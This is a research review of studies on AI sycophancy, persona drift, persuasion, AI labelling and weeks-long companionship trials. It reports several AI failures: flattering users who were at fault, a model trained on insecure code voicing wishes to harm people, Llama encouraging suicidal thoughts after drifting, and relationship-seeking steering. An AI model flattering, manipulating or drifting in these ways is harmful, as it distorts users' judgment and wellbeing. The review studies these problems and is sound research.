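Disagreement about a fact is easy to recognise, but people who ask for advice usually want to know whether they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers that they did what was right for them, it has both contradicted and flattered the user. A test that looks only for agreement would miss this.

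Across 11 models, they found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One of the tests, described in their 2025 preprint of the same title, used posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Given 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer, the models on average said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

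The preprint also reports two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a quarrel that readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that supported or challenged them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. One version affirmed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

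After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more in the right than the other group did, on a 7-point scale. They were also 0.49 points (10%) less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.45 points respectively. Age, personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects. The published version adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and again finds that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility.

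An analysis of the conversations found that the affirming model mentioned the other person less often and said less about how they might see things. This is a plausible explanation for the result, since a user who hears only about their own feelings has little reason to apologise, but the researchers did not vary this feature separately.

Both preprint experiments compared a model that supported people with one that didn't, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much from the other model making them doubt themselves. For the same reason, the results can't be compared directly with the persuasive effects in the UK experiments, which used a control group without persuasion. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

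Even so, the affirming model influenced people by making them more confident in the account they had brought to it, whereas persuasion requires changing their view. In spoken dialogue, for instance, sycophancy did not predict opinion change. Flattery could still help a persuader indirectly by making someone more willing to listen when the model later disagrees, but these experiments did not test that.

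Participants rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues warn that these preferences give developers little reason to reduce sycophancy, and that training on users' ratings can increase it further. A single conversation can't show whether people would become attached to such a model over weeks.

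## Does it matter who the model appears to be and whether it stays in character?

In the sycophancy experiments, people trusted a chat model set up as a flattering adviser more than one set up as a blunt adviser. People evidently react to the character a model presents as well as to its arguments. Several experiments have tested whether it matters if this character seems human, and in most of them it made little difference. Much less is known about whether it matters if the character stays the same.

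### How a model comes to have a character

The persona selection model holds that post-training refines one of the many characters a language model has learned to simulate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for. To continue the story, a language model needs some representation of what David wants and how he might behave. The same ability lets it continue a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, so developers can get a rudimentary assistant without post-training. In one early case, they put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

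Marks and colleagues treat every training example as evidence about what sort of character would write that reply. This would explain why a model trained to put security flaws into code that users had asked for also began to express a wish to harm people, which the training examples never mentioned. A programmer who sabotages a customer's code is more likely than others to be malicious in general. The model did not develop this wish when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, since complying with a request is no sign of malice. The warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues carried out may have reduced accuracy in a similar way, if kind characters in the original training text often tell white lies.

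Some of the human manner also seems to come from that text. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but describes human-like behaviour as the default. A Claude model running a vending machine business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A developer would have had no obvious reason to train it to say that.

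Some evidence from inside the models supports this account. Lu and colleagues took two models that had not yet been post-trained and shifted their activations along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. When shifted towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as having supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often as having a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for traits such as sycophancy change mostly early in pretraining and keep refining after that. Models therefore have an internal representation of sycophancy before any rater has preferred a flattering reply. However, Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and much of the evidence would also fit a looser claim that models reuse what they learned earlier.

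### Measuring whether the character stays the same

A model's tone, the facts it states about itself and its opinions can each change while the others stay the same. Ines's adviser might remain dry and practical but say one evening that it has walked down her street and the next that it cannot walk. Or it might describe itself consistently but drop its reservation about the delivery rules without saying so.

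Researchers can measure tone by training a classifier to recognise who is speaking and comparing its accuracy on early and late turns. *Point of Order* (2025) used this method on long simulations of civic meetings in which models played particular speakers. When the models had only written instructions, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 between early and late turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.080 for models trained on the speakers' own words, which were steadier in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. The measure is approximate because the classifier may recognise speakers by their favourite subjects as well as their tone.

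*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes two scores for whether a character's stated facts stay consistent. The line-to-line score falls when a new line contradicts an earlier one. The other score uses questions written by a language model, such as what the character does for a living, and compares answers based on the original description with answers based on the conversation so far. Both were designed for models that play human users but would work equally well for an assistant.

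*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to follow opinions. Before each turn, the software gives a separate copy of the model the conversation so far and a fixed set of questions. The answers never enter the real conversation. The software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates

drift at turn t = distance between the answers at turn t and the answers at the start

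This avoids a problem that Moore and colleagues had with people, whose opinions might change because they were asked repeatedly. But the distance is an imperfect measure of opinion. "I support the street closure" and "I oppose the street closure" share most of their words and may be close together, while two differently worded statements of support may be far apart. Asking the copy for a rating from 0 to 100, as researchers do with people, would be more direct.

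### Drift in long conversations

Models can lose their assigned character quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also cites a study in which instructing models to debate made their personas less stable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to argue in character. In both studies, models talked to other models, with no person to keep the conversation on topic.

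Lu and colleagues measured drift with what they call the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in all other roles

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing. All three drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

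The drift was uneven, however, and the model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in character, while emotional confessions and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. If this is right, a distressed user could bring the usual assistant back by asking a practical question, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

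Leaving the assistant character makes harmful replies more likely. Lu and colleagues had a model play one of 275 roles in its first reply, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the next reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmfulness also depends on the role, as an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

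They also tried to prevent the drift, using a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis and τ is a floor. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. A reply at 7 stays as it is, because 7 − 5 is positive and the minimum is therefore 0. A reply at 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v, bringing the reply to 5. Applying the floor reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in two models without lowering their scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best one. It also comes from prompts designed to push the model into a harmful role in one step, not from long conversations.

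### Does a consistent character persuade more?

The large persuasion experiments don't show whether staying in character matters, because Hackenburg, Costello and their colleagues did not vary it. A direct test would compare how far two versions of a model shift people's views when both present the same facts. One version would keep the same tone, account of itself and opinions throughout, and the other would change one of these halfway through.

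The evidence is indirect and mixed. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, argue on theoretical grounds that a sudden change in an agent's character could strike people as manipulative. Older research on people partly supports this. In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, two actors in a group of six called blue slides green. When the actors did this every time, the other participants agreed in about 8% of their answers, but when the actors wavered, agreement was about 1%. A person who sticks to an unpopular view may seem to have a reason for it. A chat model's consistency may not have the same effect, because people may attribute it to the developer's programming.

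Vonschallen and colleagues also list "commitment and consistency" among the well-known principles of persuasion, but this refers to the listener's wish to act in line with their own earlier commitments. The petition campaign used this principle by leading people through a series of small commitments, so its success is not evidence about whether the model needs to be consistent.

However, the number of claims accounted for most of the differences between groups of persuaders in the expert comparison, so character can explain little of the difference in a single conversation. Those conversations were also about policy and short enough that serious drift was unlikely. A steady character may therefore add little to one political argument, though an obvious contradiction could still make the model less persuasive. In the quiz, people became less willing to follow Claude after it had argued for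 an answer they knew to be wrong. If consistency matters, it probably matters more to someone who returns to the same model for weeks and would notice a change.

### When people take a model for a human

With the right instructions, a model can pass for a person in a short chat. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators talked to a human and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with the 50% expected from guessing and 23% for ELIZA, a program from 1966. Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5 and a large Llama model did as well as humans among participants recruited through Prolific but not among students.

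Results from the wider public are less dramatic. In an earlier game described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Those paired with a model recognised it as one 60% of the time.

Models that try to persuade are much easier to recognise as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot, and between 98% and 99% knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had not been told. The chatbot's long, polished replies full of facts probably made this obvious. This suggests a trade-off between persuading people and passing as human. In the expert comparison, the slowed-down model with short messages seemed more human but was less persuasive.

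### Does an AI label weaken the effect?

Some labeling experiments compare an AI label with no label, which shows what a disclosure rule would change. Others compare an AI label with a claim that a human is writing, which shows what a persuader could gain by lying.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a written GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those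 labelled as human-written, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons and needs repeating.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* extended the test to live conversations. A prominent AI label, shown before and during the chat, made no practical difference to how far opinions moved (13.1 points with it and 12.6 without). It also hardly changed how warm or manipulative people found the chatbot. Almost everyone recognised the AI anyway, so the label added no new information, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The persuasive effect fell by about half only when the researchers also disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade people, and how.

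The evidence on pretending to be human is mixed. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o talk with 955 people and argue against an unfounded belief each of them held. They introduced it as either an AI or an "expert" and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and other unfounded beliefs by 5, and neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference. However, the word "expert" only implied a human. In that group, 45% later wrote as if their partner had been a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

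In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had chatbots discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who were explicitly told they were talking to either an AI or a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by almost twice as much with the human label, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better because people might feel less judged by a machine. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom.

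| Experiment | Comparison | Difference with the AI label (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, written message | AI or human expert | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| Gallegos and colleagues, written message | AI or no label | 0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, conversation | AI or no label | 0.1 (−2.0 to 2.1) |
| Boissin and colleagues, conversation | AI or "expert" | not significant |
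| Ballot and colleagues, conversation | AI or human | −5.9 (−9.2 to −2.6) |

Negative numbers mean the AI label weakened the effect. All intervals are 95% intervals except the one in the third row, which is 90%.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more suspicious of AI when their health is at stake, or that attitudes to AI had worsened since the earlier experiment. But part of the gap may come from their analysis. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group, and made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. If trusting people are easier to persuade, this would have favoured the human label. Had those 87 people moved only as far as the AI group did, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 5.9. That is still considerable, so pretending to be human could help an AI persuade people on some subjects. Neither experiment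 tested whether people who believed the pretence would react differently on finding out.

People's beliefs about a model's opinions may also affect how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had been led to see a model as politically biased found it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their views. A reputation for neutrality would therefore help a model persuade people, even if it had a bias that no one had noticed.

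### The AI's Poker Face

Almost all the experiments so far instructed a model to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that instruction. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o, which they could interrupt, for an average of about ten minutes and 16 turns. Everyone then answered the question again.

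Frantzi and colleagues told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far, each only if its position was tenable. They did not instruct either version to persuade, and they gave a third version no stance. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views without talking to a model.

| Model's stance | Shift compared with the control group (0 to 10 scale) |
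|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| None assigned | −0.37 |

All three shifts were statistically significant, equivalent to about 10, 4 and 4 points on the 100-point scale used in the UK text experiments. The model with no assigned stance moved people towards "not far enough", especially those who had started on the other side. Frantzi and colleagues infer that GPT-4o has a default leaning on this subject, which helps it when it argues in that direction and hinders it otherwise.

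The transcripts fit this explanation. When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the user's own reasons in 85%. When it argued the opposite, it addressed those reasons in only 52%, hedged more and changed the subject about twice as often. With users who disagreed, it addressed their reasons in just 24.5% of conversations. Similarly, the models in the election experiments made more factual errors when they argued for right-wing candidates.

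The imbalance looks smaller when measured from the model's default conversation. Compared with that default, the instruction to argue "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points, and the instruction to argue "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way. The two instructions may have been about equally effective, with the default leaning added to one and subtracted from the other. If so, the default would still matter, but the results would not show that the model argued badly for the position it leaned against. There may also be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge.

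The default shift itself may have another explanation. The control group spoke to a recorder, while the others spoke to a polite conversational partner, and people may moderate what they say about feminism after any such conversation. Comparing the model with a human who stated no view would help separate the two explanations. The study also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

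Frantzi and colleagues then looked at sycophancy, which they defined broadly. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided a real challenge, even if it disagreed in a softened way. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified all 452 conversations, after the researchers had checked its judgements against their own coding of a smaller set. By this measure, 98% of conversations with no assigned stance were sycophantic, compared with 87% of those with one.

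People who talked to a sycophantic model felt that it agreed with them more, felt better afterwards and found it more persuasive. But their opinions did not move measurably further (the estimated difference was −0.05 points on a 0 to 10 scale). People also rated the arguments about equally persuasive whichever side the model took, although the actual shifts in opinion differed. The model stayed friendly when its arguments became weaker.

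Sycophancy may have affected opinion even though the study found no effect. Only about 40 conversations were not sycophantic, leaving few for comparison. The interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 points, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the model's default shift. The researchers also did not randomly assign sycophancy, whereas Cheng and colleagues did when they found that affirmation made people more certain they were in the right. Both findings could hold if flattery makes people more confident in their own conduct but does little to change their politics.

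A stable default opinion could matter most in the aggregate. Human advisers lean in different directions, so much of their influence on a population cancels out. A model used by hundreds of millions of people leans the same way in every conversation, so even a shift too small for any user to notice would not cancel out. It is unknown how much of the four-point shift would last, or would appear if people chose the subject themselves.

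### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how models answer ordinary requests for information or advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and one of five other models answered. They ran every combination twice, once with instructions to persuade and once without, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

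Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the models' replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, even though nobody had asked the models to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, followed by framing, in 34%. Of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

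The models' replies varied with the subject but little with the user's style. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more than the other models on logic and evidence, while Qwen3 offered more affirmation and positive emotion. When instructed to persuade, the models used more logic and framing, and the share of replies inviting users to reflect fell to 4%.

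Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades, so their results don't show that the models persuaded someone in nearly every reply. If Ines asks why her oven keeps tripping the fuse and the model explains that a damp heating element can leak current, the explanation counts as an appeal to logic, even though there was no opinion to change. Almost every helpful answer uses some technique on the list, so counting techniques doesn't separate influence from explanation. The comparison with Reddit is also uneven, because a chat model's long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment does.

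The users were language models too, so no person's opinion could have changed. Measuring an effect would require real people, some of whom get the same facts without the technique. Frantzi and colleagues had real people but did not assign the techniques to participants, so their experiment can't show which techniques changed opinions.

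## What happens when people talk to the same model for weeks?

In the persuasion experiments, most people talked to a model once. Finding out whether people become attached to a model requires them to talk to it many times. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model repeatedly over four weeks and varied how hard the model tried to befriend them. In a second trial, 1,506 people talked to the model only once.

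### A steering vector as a dose

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's activations to set its friendliness, like the dose of a drug. Instructing a model to be friendly is simpler, but it is hard to say in words exactly how friendly it should be, and users can talk the model out of it.

They first had language models write thousands of example conversations with two possible replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that kept its distance. From about 16,000 such examples they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that matches the activations at one layer of the model. Training adjusted these numbers until adding them made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting them made the distant one more likely. In a conversation, the software then computes

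h ← h + λ × v

where h is the activations, v is the vector and λ is the dose. If one activation is 5 and the matching number in the vector is 2, a dose of 0.5 raises the activation to 6 and a dose of −1 lowers it to 3. At a dose of 0, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations with a model steered at different doses. At higher doses, they found the model more sociable and personal, and they rated its text about equally coherent at every dose. The researchers also had simulated users ask models to change their style halfway through a conversation. The steered model's friendliness changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that only followed a written instruction.

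The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The friendlier versions in the trial probably also agreed with people more, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

### What the trial compared

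Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 participants to each of the five doses. Independently of the dose, half the participants discussed personal subjects such as health, careers and relationships with the model, and the other half debated UK policy with it. Half had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 1,820 stayed until the end, and dropout did not depend on which version they had.

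The main results compare the two warm versions (the positive doses) with the two cold versions (the negative doses). A gap between them could mean that warmth had an effect, that coldness had the opposite effect, or both.

People in the single-exposure trial had one session of 30 to 40 minutes and filled in a follow-up survey after a month without the model. Kirk and colleagues randomized the versions within this trial too, but they did not randomize who had one session and who had a month of them. They recruited both groups from the same pool, so the groups should be similar, but comparisons between one session and a month are still weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

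### Liking and wanting

The distinction between liking a conversation and wanting more of it comes from addiction research. A gambler, for example, may keep going back to the machines after he stops enjoying them.

After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked people how engaging and likeable the model was. On average over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. About half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions and starting to enjoy them.

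The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were over for the week. Ratings were 6.0 points higher for the warm versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones.

This measure is indirect, because participants could not choose to have extra sessions, which would have been a clearer sign of wanting. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose both the model and a paid daily routine, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Everyone was losing that routine, though, so losing it can't explain why people who had a warm version were sadder.

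The subject of the conversations mattered as well as the model's manner:

| Rating (0 to 100) | Warm minus cold versions | Personal minus political subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Reliance on the model | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
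| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |

The subject of the conversations affected people's reliance on the model more than its friendliness did. People who discussed personal subjects relied on it more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured reliance. They asked people whether they had acted on the AI's advice and wanted to discuss their problems with it between sessions, and someone who had spent the week debating rail policy would have had little advice to act on.

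In a human friendship, excitement often fades while mutual understanding deepens. In the trial, people's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that the attachment was not maturing as a friendship would.

### The strongest effect came from moderate doses

Ratings of engagement, attachment, friendship and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone may enjoy a model's humour but be put off when it claims to have had a childhood.

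Commercial models may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.39. The peak's location is uncertain because the trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The estimate for commercial models also depends on another language model's ratings of their replies to 100 prompts.

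### Saying goodbye

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that they were about to shut down the servers. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish the study immediately, and 44% said goodbye. Doing so took extra time for no extra pay, which makes it a better test of attachment than a rating. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 against 35.9).

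People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but the coldest version also had a high rate, so the average goodbye rate did not differ between the warm and cold versions. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt worse about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. They may have hoped for a friendlier reply.

Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after a single session as after a month, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The increase from 28% to 44% may therefore be a better estimate of what a month of conversations adds, but this comparison was not randomized.

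### One additional person in 23

An average can hide people who react in opposite ways. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month:

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They call the last combination a dependency profile, because these people wanted the model more while liking it less. To measure how much the warm versions contributed, they calculated the number needed to harm, which medical researchers use for side effects:

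number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the profile on warm versions − share on cold versions)

Roughly 25% of people who talked to a warm version had the dependency profile, compared with 21% of those who talked to a cold one. This difference of about 4.3 percentage points amounts to one extra person with the profile for every 23 who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one. Most of the people with the profile on a warm version would therefore probably have had it on a cold one too. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal subjects with a warm version and people who debated policy with a cold one, at one extra person for every 11.

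Even a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness would be enough to fit this profile, so these figures do not mean that one person in 23 became addicted. The profile also does not show that someone had lost control of their use or neglected other parts of their life. The evidence for the figure of 23 is modest. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and its p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in the more common two-sided test. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger.

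### Memory made little difference

In the memory condition, the model received GPT-4o's summaries of earlier sessions. Participants rated how well the model remembered them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without memory. Memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the model or on their wellbeing, but it did make them see the model as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points).

One possible reason is that a friendly manner can create an impression of memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those given a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on remembering them than those given a cold version. Four weeks of short sessions may also have given the model little worth remembering. Ines, the bakery owner, might care more about an adviser's memory after a year of problems with the oven and the council.

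### Wellbeing and beliefs about consciousness

People felt 2.5 points better right after talking to a warm version of the model than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not carry over into general wellbeing. Before and after the trial, Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression, anxiety and social contact to score people's emotional and social health. The effects of the warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was not significant.

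People who discussed personal subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-exposure group, they were no worse off, while the people who debated policy had improved by 0.09. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that four weeks of personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, but this again relies on comparing groups that were not randomized.

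The warm versions also changed what people thought about AI. Participants still saw their model as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm versions moved their ratings 14.5 points towards "friend". People who had talked to a warm version rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious or having feelings. A single session had no detectable effect on the second rating a month later. Most people still believed that AI is not conscious.

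The trial could also show whether a friendlier model is more persuasive. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately.

### Other trials lasting weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, which the MIT Media Lab ran with researchers from OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

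The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some advantages of voice that disappeared with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomize how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

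Neither trial had a group that spent the month without a chatbot, so the trials can show whether one kind of model is worse than another but not whether people would be better off without one. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a larger French experiment, reported in a working paper, that did include such a group. Half of the 12,365 adults had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and slightly more depressed than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

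Osmonbekov doesn't say how large the differences were. With more than 6,000 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small for most individuals to notice.

Other studies found that companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas reports that people in his experiments felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The relief was similar to that from talking to a human stranger, and greater than that from journaling or watching YouTube. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the relief. The benefit recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one.

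*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports a less favourable result. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted another student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions. Memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so the lack of it may not have mattered much here. The meeting could have mattered more, since a fellow student might become a real friend.

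### Why the results disagree

These studies compare chatbots with different things and measure loneliness at different times:

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| French experiment (Osmonbekov) | 4 weeks | Normal life | Worse |
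| UBC | 2 weeks | Journaling | No difference |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Texting another student | Worse |
| De Freitas, own experiments | One session to one week | Journaling or YouTube | Better after each session |
| Student study (De Freitas) | 6 weeks | No companion | Better |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an hour without changing how lonely they feel in general. This fits the results of studies by De Freitas and by Kirk and colleagues, which both found that mood improved after each session but with no lasting benefit.

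The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of calling a friend may become lonelier, even if the chatbot is pleasant, while someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone may lose nothing.

The clearest conflict is between the French experiment and the six-week student study, since both compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. The product may explain the difference, because the students had a companion designed for wellbeing, whereas the French participants had general personal conversations. One of the French researchers, Louis Fréget, told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Expectations may also contribute, because people know when they have been given a wellness app, and those who expect it to help may report that it did.

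The participants differ as well. First-year students are surrounded by other new students who also want friends, so an app that encourages them to go out can work quickly. People who already use companions bring habits with them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk once a week to a plain chatbot that none of them had used before. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved close to how they saw their own companions. A few conversations may therefore be enough for an experienced user to start treating a new model like the old one, though the study had no comparison group of people without a companion.

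### After a year

To study longer use, researchers have to rely on surveys of people who chose to use a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults who used the companion service Character.AI. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them answered again.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues think this reduced contact mainly explains the link between heavy engagement and lower wellbeing.

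Their own figures suggest a smaller role for in-person contact. They used standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation. For intensity of use, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact is

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The first number is the link between chatbot use and in-person contact, and the second is the link between in-person contact and wellbeing. The part of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing that in-person contact did not explain was −0.06, which was not statistically significant but was more than twice as large as the explained part.

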